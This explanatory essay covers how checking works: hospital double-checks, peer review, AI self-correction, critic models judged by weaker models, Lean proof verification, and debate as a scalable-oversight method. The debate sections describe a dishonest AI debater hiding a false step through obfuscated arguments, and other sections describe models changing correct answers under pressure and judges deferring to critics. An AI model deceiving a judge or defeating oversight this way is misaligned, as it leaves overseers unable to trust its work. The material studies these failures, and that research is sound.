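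Competition therefore does little harm when people can check who is right without relying on the competitors' word. For example, two departments competing for a budget may still correct each other's forecasts if both can see last year's sales figures. Without such a check, each side has reason to withhold information that would help the other. The same problem arises when AI systems argue for opposing sides.

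### A second nurse at the bedside

Most checking at work involves no disagreement. Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify a medicine before the first nurse gives it, and the second nurse has no view of their own to defend. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared what the observers saw with the patients' records.

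Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a complete check for 93.5 per cent of them, but only 36 of those checks, about 1 per cent, were independent. In the rest, which the researchers call primed checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying "that's 7.5 millilitres" while holding up the syringe.

Where policy required double-checks, they had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, plausible range 0.65 to 1.21). If 20 per cent of doses without a complete double-check contained an error, about 18 per cent of doses with one would too, but anything from 14 to 23 per cent would fit the data. The range is wide partly because only 231 doses had no check or an incomplete one. The study included just 36 independent checks, too few to show much about whether those work.

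Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and these were less likely to contain errors (odds ratio 0.71). On the same assumption, errors would fall from 20 to about 15 per cent. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a particular doubt, so the second nurse knows where to look. But nurses who ask may also be more careful to begin with. Since nobody assigned the checks at random, the study can't separate these explanations.

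Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Whether this time is well spent depends on how many errors the checks prevent. An older randomised trial in Australia, covering 129,234 doses, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. At 6.4 minutes a check, a hospital would spend about 124 hours to prevent one error. But that trial relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors. If the true rate is 200 per 1,000 and a second nurse prevents the same proportion, preventing one error would take less than two hours.

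Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed that trial and 12 other studies and found too little evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. They rated only three as good. One of these, in a Finnish hospital, found much lower odds of an error after a double-check (odds ratio 0.44), but again the checks were not randomly assigned.

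Another was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted errors and recorded who caught them. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) describes a newer simulation in which doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants looked for hazards in preparing an opioid. The table shows how often participants in each simulation caught the planted errors.

| Who was looking | Planted error | Caught by |
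|---|---|---|
| One nurse | Wrong dose | 9% |
| Nurse with a double-check | Wrong dose | 33% |
| One nurse | Wrong drug | 54% |
| Nurse with a double-check | Wrong drug | 100% |
| Staff in the opioid simulation | Wrong strength or form of the drug | 55% |
| Staff in the opioid simulation | Allergy listed in the patient's record | 55% |
| Staff in the opioid simulation | Different names on wristband and record | 60% |
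| Staff in the opioid simulation | Expired drug | 63% |

If one nurse catches 9 per cent of dose errors, two working independently should catch 17 per cent (1 − 0.91²). For wrong drugs, the same calculation gives 79 per cent. The double-checked group did better than both figures, but the study was small and the two groups handled different drugs: double-checks applied to insulin, which nurses may treat with more care anyway.

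Even a conscientious second look can miss the faulty step. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), staff had 29 chances to intercept an error at the double-check, and all 29 errors reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses did check the faulty step and saw nothing wrong with it. In the other 15 they apparently never checked it. The remedies differ, because a better list of what to check could help with the 15 and would do nothing for the 14. (The hit rate may have been above zero, since errors that somebody corrected might not have entered the count.)

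The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US organisation, replied to the review by Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It still recommends independent double-checks, used judiciously. The evidence doesn't rule out this position, since most studies tested whatever checks nurses happened to make, independent or not. But large trials of truly independent checks are still needed to confirm it.

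### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Scientific journals ask experts to look for faults in a paper before publishing it. Unlike the second nurse, these reviewers have time, specialist knowledge and explicit permission to object. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and used them to test about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 per cent of the planted errors.

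Other tests had similar results. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment in which Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, reviewers found only a fifth of the gaps in how a set of randomised trials reported their methods and results.

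These hit rates measure the share of errors that reviewers found. Reviewers may stop more than 30 per cent of bad papers, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other eight errors. Schroter's reviewers found fewer errors when they did not recommend rejection, which is consistent with this. The experiments planted errors in every paper, so they can't show how often reviewers object to sound work.

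Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect because some errors are harder to find than others. If three reviewers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding any error, together they would find 66 per cent of errors. Suppose instead that half the errors are ones each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of finding, and that none of them can find the other half. Each reviewer still finds 30 per cent on average, but three together find only 47 per cent, and adding more reviewers like them would never raise the total above 50 per cent. An editor would do better to add someone who can find the other half, such as a statistician.

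Training peer reviewers has made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies with 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts, and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably did little or nothing to make authors report their work more completely.

### When each checker relies on the other

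People often put less effort into shared tasks, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies and found a moderate average effect (0.44), which was smaller or absent when others could see each person's contribution. Checking is especially prone to loafing because others can't tell whether a checker who finds nothing searched hard or barely looked.

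Suppose one inspector working alone catches 70 per cent of faults. Adding a second who is just as careful, and whose misses are independent of the first's, brings the total to 91 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 45 per cent, the two together catch about 70 per cent (1 − 0.55²), no more than one inspector working alone.

Checkers may relax without noticing. In 2023 Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half saw boards on which a robot had already marked defects. The robot was nearly always right, but it missed several defects towards the end. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the defects it missed, while those following the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched about as much of each board and took about as long. Those following the robot seem to have paid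 less attention as they looked, so a rule about how long to spend would not have helped.

### What separates a real check from a formality

In a primed check, the second person already knows the answer they are supposed to find. Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms, the prescription is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 milligrams per millilitre. The correct dose is 180 milligrams, or 7.5 millilitres. If the first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms, they will draw up about 13 millilitres. A second nurse who hears "21 kilos, so 13 millilitres" can calculate correctly and still approve the mistake. To catch it, the second nurse has to read the weight from the chart and work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's numbers, then compare.

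Hiding the first answer is not enough if both people work from the same faulty copy, so the second nurse needs the original prescription and the child's actual weight. A 60-page report is too long to redo from scratch in practice, but its author could choose the three or four figures the conclusion depends on and ask a colleague to derive them from the source data. The colleague can read the argument afterwards, so that it doesn't influence the figures.

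Accountability matters too, but signing a report does little by itself. In the 1998 experiment on peer review, reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more errors than those who stayed anonymous. Readers can tell from a signature who did the check, but not what they missed. Checkers probably need to hear about missed errors that came to light later, as the traders in the card markets learned what their choices had earned. Checkers should also hear which of their objections were unfounded. If they are penalized only for missed errors, they can protect themselves by objecting to everything, which raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

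Finally, the checker has to be able to object without being penalised for it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. The nurses also faced interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and too few colleagues free to help. A checker who delays a busy colleague and turns out to be wrong faces immediate irritation, while the benefit of a caught error goes to someone else. Managers can make it easier to object by allowing time for the check and by thanking people for reasonable objections that prove mistaken.

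Records can hide the difference, because a completed form shows only that somebody signed it. In the opioid simulation, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check. The dose was the step they checked most often, and even that only 48 per cent of the time. Some signs suggest that a check has become a formality:

- The second signature follows the first within seconds, or one person signs a whole batch at the end of the day.
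- The checker can't say what answer they reached, or which document they used to reach it.
- The checker asks the author to confirm doubtful points and never goes to the source.
- Objections concern spelling and layout, while errors in the substance turn up later.
- Months pass without an objection, although other evidence shows that errors are getting through.

A long run without objections may also mean that the work is good. Planting errors in the work will show whether the checkers are catching mistakes, but nobody must be able to act on those errors, so a hospital would need to use a simulation. Checkers should know that such tests happen but not when. If they miss most of the planted errors, the organisation should first find out whether they skipped the faulty step or looked at it and saw nothing wrong. If they skipped it, a clearer procedure or more time may be enough. If they looked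 and approved it, they need to work out their own answer before seeing the one they are checking, or someone with different knowledge needs to do the checking.

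## Using a critic to check an AI's answer

The critic of an AI model's answer can be the same model, another model, a person working with a model's help, or a program that tests the answer. Using the same model is easiest, but the critic then has all the solver's blind spots.

### Asking the same model again

As Stav and colleagues recount, Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback. Some of the gains in other studies had depended on using the answer key to decide which answers to revise. A model that revises only wrong answers can't spoil a right one, so its accuracy can't fall. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had often led researchers to overstate how well self-correction works.

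Newer models can correct themselves well when the answer is easy to check. Stav and colleagues tested five models on a logic problem called SAT, in which the solver chooses whether each of several statements is true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Suppose the conditions are "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C". Making A and C true and B false satisfies all three. Finding a solution to a long list can be very hard, but checking one only requires going down the list.

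The table compares these problems with a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, many of them harder to check.

| Model | Logic problems, before | Logic problems, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 93% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 83% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
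| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

On the logic problems, self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average and spoiled very few right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its right answers there but gave up 38 per cent of its right answers to the multiple-choice questions. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with the same number of independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying again. For problems like these, it would also be easy to write a program that checks each attempt and keeps one that works.

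The strongest model gained only about a point on the multiple-choice questions. It may already check its work while answering, or its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) supports the second explanation. In its tests of older models, two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. Stav and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. On open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro repaired 9 per cent of its errors, while the other models repaired 14 to 24 per cent. But on multiple-choice questions it repaired 25 per cent, more than all but one of the others.

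### Do reasoning models catch their own mistakes?

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and often revise earlier steps. Researchers test whether this revision catches errors by planting a mistake in the working and letting the model continue from there.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 43 per cent of the mistakes planted in school maths problems and 82 per cent of those in a harder set. Models from another family, R1, openly corrected fewer than 6 per cent of the mistakes planted in the school maths problems, but in 55 to 78 per cent of cases they gave the right final answer while the mistake stayed in the working.

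A critic reading a model's working may find a real fault in it and wrongly conclude that the final answer is wrong too. The critic should therefore check the answer separately, for example by putting it back into the original problem.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models not trained as reasoning models can also recover from planted mistakes. But they are less likely to correct their own mistakes than someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* measures this "blind spot" as the proportional loss of accuracy. If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the mistake is the user's, and 28 per cent when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. That is close to the average for the 14 models tested. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41 per cent.

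Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models could often correct the mistake but didn't look for it unprompted. Their training may explain this, because words such as "wait" and "however" hardly ever appear in the example answers that developers use to train ordinary models but are common in the ones for reasoning models.

However, when a model's answer was pasted into a new conversation and presented as somebody else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of the mistakes they had made naturally and left uncorrected. They may be unable to recognise the rest, whoever seems to have made them.

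### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information about the problem. But people mostly ask this when they suspect a mistake, so a model trained on human conversation may treat the question as evidence that it was wrong. The wording also matters. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, Llama 3 8B gave up far more right answers when told to look for problems than when just asked to answer again.

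Stav and colleagues found an extreme case in a word game where a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had the chance to reconsider its clues, it changed them on about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell by a tenth. If a model changes nearly every answer on request, we can't use the changes to tell which of its first answers were bad.

It is better to ask for a specific check. For the bat-and-ball problem, a user could ask what the bat must cost if the two together cost $1.10, and how much more that is than the ball. If the model said the ball costs 10 cents, the answers are $1.00 and 90 cents, which shows the mistake because the bat should cost $1.00 more than the ball. If it said 5 cents, the answers are $1.05 and $1.00, which confirms that it was right.

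### Another model with the same mistake

A different model has no earlier answer of its own to defend, but, as described earlier, two models often make the same mistake.

Adding more critics helps less than one would hope. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small models judged whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were right. The best single judge was correct 89.55 per cent of the time. The researchers then took majority votes from every possible panel of three among the five best judges. The best panel was correct only 89.61 per cent of the time, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

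### A strong critic and a weaker judge

Another arrangement uses one model as the critic and a second, weaker model as the judge. The judge is in a similar position to a person deciding whether to accept work they couldn't have done themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested three such pairings on 976 programming competition problems and two on 120 logic puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

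In each pairing, the stronger model was both solver and critic. The critic read the solver's answer and could either agree or disagree with it. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts under each arrangement. "Solver's defence" is consultancy, in which nobody opposes the solver. In "full debate", the solver and critic also argued with each other over two rounds.

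| Stronger model and judge | Critic's own verdict | Judge, answer only | Judge, solver's defence | Judge, one critique | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 9% | 24% | 19% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 22% | 37% | 30% | 20% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B (code) | 11% | 22% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B (code) | 20% | 17% | 18% | 18% | 17% |
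| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B (code) | 24% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 22% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and made little difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues mainly used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. If 70 per cent of answers are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41. In the first three pairings, the score was 14 to 16 points higher with a full debate than with only the solver's defence. In the other two, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance, though the experiment might not have detected gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

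The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. After hearing only the solver, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 18 per cent of all the answers it saw, compared with 8 per cent after a debate. It wrongly rejected fewer than 1 per cent in either case. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected many right answers when it saw only the answer, apparently because it couldn't solve the puzzles itself. The critic mostly led it to accept those right answers.

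### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the answer. The first two columns of figures show that the critic gave far fewer wrong verdicts than the judge in the three successful pairings. The larger gpt-oss model gave more wrong verdicts than the judge, and the two models in the last pairing gave about the same number.

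A critic needs to do more than check answers better than it produces them. The critics in all five pairings could solve between 60 and 74 per cent of the problems, but scored 76 to 91 per cent when judging answers.

Second, the judge must check the objection and not just repeat it. The researchers had a model read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by working through the program with a particular input. In the successful pairings, judges did so at least 78 per cent of the time under every arrangement. The gpt-oss judge did so 82 per cent of the time after the solver's defence, but only 31 per cent after a debate and 16 per cent after a single critique. When it saw two opinions, it seems to have relied on them instead of checking for itself. No person verified the model's classifications, but errors in them are unlikely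 to explain so large a drop.

In one programming problem, the critic's objection helped the judge find a mistake. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram that starts from a single node, so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given total. A node's branch is the node and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top node's branch contains three nodes and the other two contain one each. The solver's program rejected only totals below 3, so it treated 3 and 4 as possible. Without the critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a case with three nodes and found the mistake.

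In another problem, the gpt-oss judge rejected a good objection. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, when it should have printed 1. The critic pointed to this input but wrongly predicted an output of 0. The judge described a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99 per cent.

Critics usually accepted wrong answers for a related reason. They had adopted the solver's view of the problem and checked only whether the answer was consistent with it. On one logic puzzle, for example, the solver claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them flipped. A judge confirmed that the answer matched this claim but missed that one of the puzzle's own examples contradicted it.

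Five pairings is a small sample for a general rule. Both conditions held in three of them and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain why both conditions held. Elasky and colleagues treat the rule as a hypothesis.

### When one critique is enough

The last two columns of the table are almost the same. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases after a single critique as after a full debate. With the larger Qwen models, the single critique needed about half as much computation as the full debate. If a first objection doesn't settle the matter, running a test is probably a better use of effort than asking for a rebuttal.

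Extra computation alone doesn't explain the critic's benefit, at least for the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues compared having one solver produce and defend an answer with having two solvers each do so. Adding the second solver made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge's accuracy and lowered the smaller one's.

Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model reduced the gain from debate from 14 points to 3, because the larger model was much better at judging undefended answers. The original instructions had also inflated the gain. They told the judge to be suspicious of the solver and to build its own test, which led the smaller judge to reject many right answers when it was given only one side. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7 points.

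The judges in the successful pairings were also about as accurate as the critic. Someone willing to trust the critic could therefore accept its verdict without a judge. A separate judge is more useful when someone else has to take responsibility for the decision or has reason to doubt the critic's motives.

### Faults that don't exist

Critics sometimes object to a fault that isn't there. Going by the figures in Elasky and colleagues' paper, the critics objected to 1 to 3 per cent of right answers on the logic puzzles and 4 to 16 per cent on the programming problems. Their hit rates ranged from 47 to 78 per cent.

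In one case the critic worked through a correct program by hand but left out a step that reduced a running count. It concluded that the program would print −1, when the right output was 3. The solver pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty calculation. A wrong account of what a program does can look convincing until somebody runs it, so it is harder to expose than a wrong objection to a logic puzzle, which anyone can compare with the examples.

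A judge told to keep looking for mistakes can also invent one in a correct answer, even when the solver and critic agree on it. The larger Qwen pairing's judge rejected a correct program that both had approved, wrongly flagging one line as overwriting the wrong item in a list when the line just before it prevented that.

### Judges that accept too much

AI judges more often make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. The Elasky study tested five pairings in four arrangements, and in 14 of the 20 combinations, accepting wrong answers made up at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors. This happened even though most of the answers were right, which gave the judges more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

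Laddha and colleagues found the same tendency in their three best judges, which made 60 to 65 per cent of their errors by accepting wrong answers. These judges were small models, but the researchers had given them the correct answer to compare with, which a real critic would not have.

Such a judge can look reliable overall and still miss a large share of errors. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes, accepting 6 of the 20 wrong answers (30 per cent) and rejecting 4 of the 80 right ones (5 per cent). About 7 per cent of the 82 answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 20 per cent before checking, so its approval makes an error much less likely but doesn't rule one out.

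Longer reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accurate. On one set of maths problems, a small model judged 96 per cent of answers correctly when limited to a quick verdict, but 86 per cent when it reasoned at length. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model followed the solver's plausible steps and overlooked the final answer. On common-sense questions, longer reasoning often improved verdicts, by up to 23 points for one model.

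Telling a judge to be strict may only replace one kind of error with another. When one small model was told to be strict and reasoned at length, its accuracy fell from 88 to 76 per cent because it started rejecting correct answers. Another model's accuracy fell 10 points when it was told to be lenient. The best judges hardly changed under either instruction when they gave quick verdicts.

### People with an AI critic

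A person can also act as the judge and use a model to look for faults. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues found that AI critics helped people catch mistakes in code written by AI models. These critics also invented problems, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, which suggests that the people rejected some of its false objections.

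A critic model can help people find more flaws without helping them make better decisions. A person might find more real flaws than before just by reporting every fault the model suggests, without checking any of them. If the model is better at the task than they are, deferring to it could also make their final decisions more accurate, so accuracy wouldn't show whether they had checked its suggestions.

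Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 70 per cent of answers correctly and the critic judges 85 per cent correctly. A reviewer who always follows the critic will also be right 85 per cent of the time. A reviewer who checks each objection, accepts 95 per cent of the critic's correct verdicts and overrules 40 per cent of its wrong ones will be right 87 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.4). Their overall accuracy is almost the same, even though only the second reviewer catches any of the critic's mistakes.

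A test of human reviewers should therefore include both cases where the critic is known to have invented a fault and cases where it is known to have missed a real error. Missed errors may be the harder test, because people can search less carefully themselves, as those who followed the robot's markings on circuit boards seem to have done. Reviewers can also write down a verdict before they read the critique. This records what they would have decided alone, so researchers can count how many correct verdicts they changed after reading the critique.

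### A checker that nobody can persuade

A program that tests an answer mechanically is unaffected by how well anyone argues for it. The most thorough example is a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs in special languages, the most popular of which is Lean.

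On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. Within about a day, Lean's users confirmed that it was correct.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish. The formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The code had to compile without errors. It also had to prove that exact statement and not a similar one, and two separate programs confirmed that it did. Finally, the proof had to be valid, and several checkers written by different people accepted it.

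Other mathematicians ran their own tests. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it had no hidden assumptions. He also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, matched the official one exactly. An altered definition in the library could have made the final statement look right but mean something else. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran an independently written checker on the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

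Checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, points out that Lean once had a bug that affected the soundness of its proofs. This is why it helped to use several checkers. Two of them also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

### What a proof checker leaves open

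A checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches the intended meaning. Suppose someone translating the bat-and-ball problem into equations writes that the bat costs $1.00, instead of $1.00 more than the ball. The checker will confirm that the ball costs 10 cents, because that follows from the equations, even though they describe a different problem.

This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement that experts had examined, but it is bigger for newer results. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem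 in its code is a lesser result from the same paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

A checked proof can also let mathematicians know that a theorem is true before they understand why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof for human readers with the help of AI models. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long, but it still takes thirteen results from the formal version without proving them in ordinary terms.

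If a checker rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, and the argument may be sound except for an omitted step. The right response is to repair the proof, not to conclude that the theorem is false.

Formal checking used to take too much work for most mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with access to a leading AI model can now use the model to check their own papers in Lean. For most other questions nobody can write a formal proof, but a program may still be able to check part of the answer, such as a calculation or a quotation.

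Programmers usually check a program with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected output. Tests can't catch errors on inputs they don't include, and they can be wrong themselves. Elasky and colleagues used AI models to review a well-known set of 1,140 programming tasks and found possible problems in 57 per cent. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January, the list should have ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. In an earlier experiment with these tasks, judges appeared to accept 90 per cent of wrong programs after a debate, and the researchers traced this largely to faulty tests and unclear instructions.

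### A procedure for checking an AI's answer

The procedure below starts with mechanical checks because they don't depend on anyone's ability to judge an argument. No experiment has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Find the parts of the answer that a program can check. Run the code, redo the calculations, and compare quotations with their sources. Write the tests before reading the answer if possible, so that they don't repeat its assumptions.

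2. Read what the program is checking. For a proof this is the formal statement and its definitions, and for code it is the tests. Try an example whose right answer you already know.

3. Give the remaining parts to a fresh critic, preferably a stronger model from a different family. Ask it to work out its own answer from the original problem before it sees the solver's. Tell it that it may agree.

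4. Ask for objections that somebody can test, such as an input that makes the program fail, or a passage in a source that contradicts the answer. "This step seems doubtful" is a reason to look again but not to change the answer.

5. Test the objection yourself, or have the judge do it. If it holds, correct the answer and repeat the mechanical checks. If it doesn't, keep the answer. If nobody can test it, mark the point as unresolved and don't let the solver and critic argue until one gives in.

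6. Before relying on the critic regularly, try it on a sample of answers that you know to be right or wrong. Compare its verdicts with those the judge reaches from the answer alone. If the critic is no better, find a different one. If it is better but the judge's verdicts don't improve, look at whether the judge is testing the objections. Include some false objections in the sample, because a judge who accepts those is deferring to the critic.

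## Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, adding rebuttals to a single critique made almost no difference. But the original argument for debate concerns work that is too long or too advanced for the judge to check even with a critic's help. In a debate, two opposing AI systems are meant to narrow their dispute to one point that the judge can check.

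### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

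For example, suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, are debating how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with that half until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count, first half | Alice's count, second half | Bob picks |
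|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 1 | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count before it, and that 9 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 splits instead of 4, but the judge would still test only one number at the end. If Alice had given the right total and split it correctly, Bob's choices would always have led to a number she had classified correctly.

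Irving and colleagues also describe mathematically how much an opponent adds. Suppose the judge can run a quick test. Working alone, the judge can settle only questions that the test answers directly. If one system supplies evidence x, the judge can settle whether any x passes the test. If an opponent can then reply with y, the judge can settle whether some x passes for every y, and each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to the questions the judge can settle. With enough rounds, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time. The proof assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge runs the test without mistakes.

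For real debates, the proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tried this informally with photographs that the judge couldn't see. If an honest player says a certain spot is a cat's green eye, a dishonest one might reply that it is a blade of grass beside a dog. The honest player can then point out that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. The liar has to keep inventing details that fit all the others, and the honest player can expose the lie by finding one that doesn't.

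Whether the assumption holds depends on the question and the judge. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes something false might reject the true premises needed to refute it. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges as one remedy.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob had to know which half of Alice's count was wrong. The original proof allowed the honest side almost unlimited computation to work out such things. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But these rules require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which gives up much of the advantage of narrowing the dispute.

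A false argument can also have so many steps that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

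Bob therefore knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false but not which one. If he guesses, the debate will probably end at a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will win. She can hide the flaw even though she doesn't know where it is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes described it in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in experiments.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing both debaters' roles. Alice, now called the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, and the size of Bob's error determines how much Alice gains or loses.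 Human judgment decides the claims at the lowest level.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can pick one and say his figure is too low. She then gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since nine of the ten are true, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero. Hiding the false claim no longer helps her, because she has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong.

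Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities without using much more computation than Alice, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts. Each extra part multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight.

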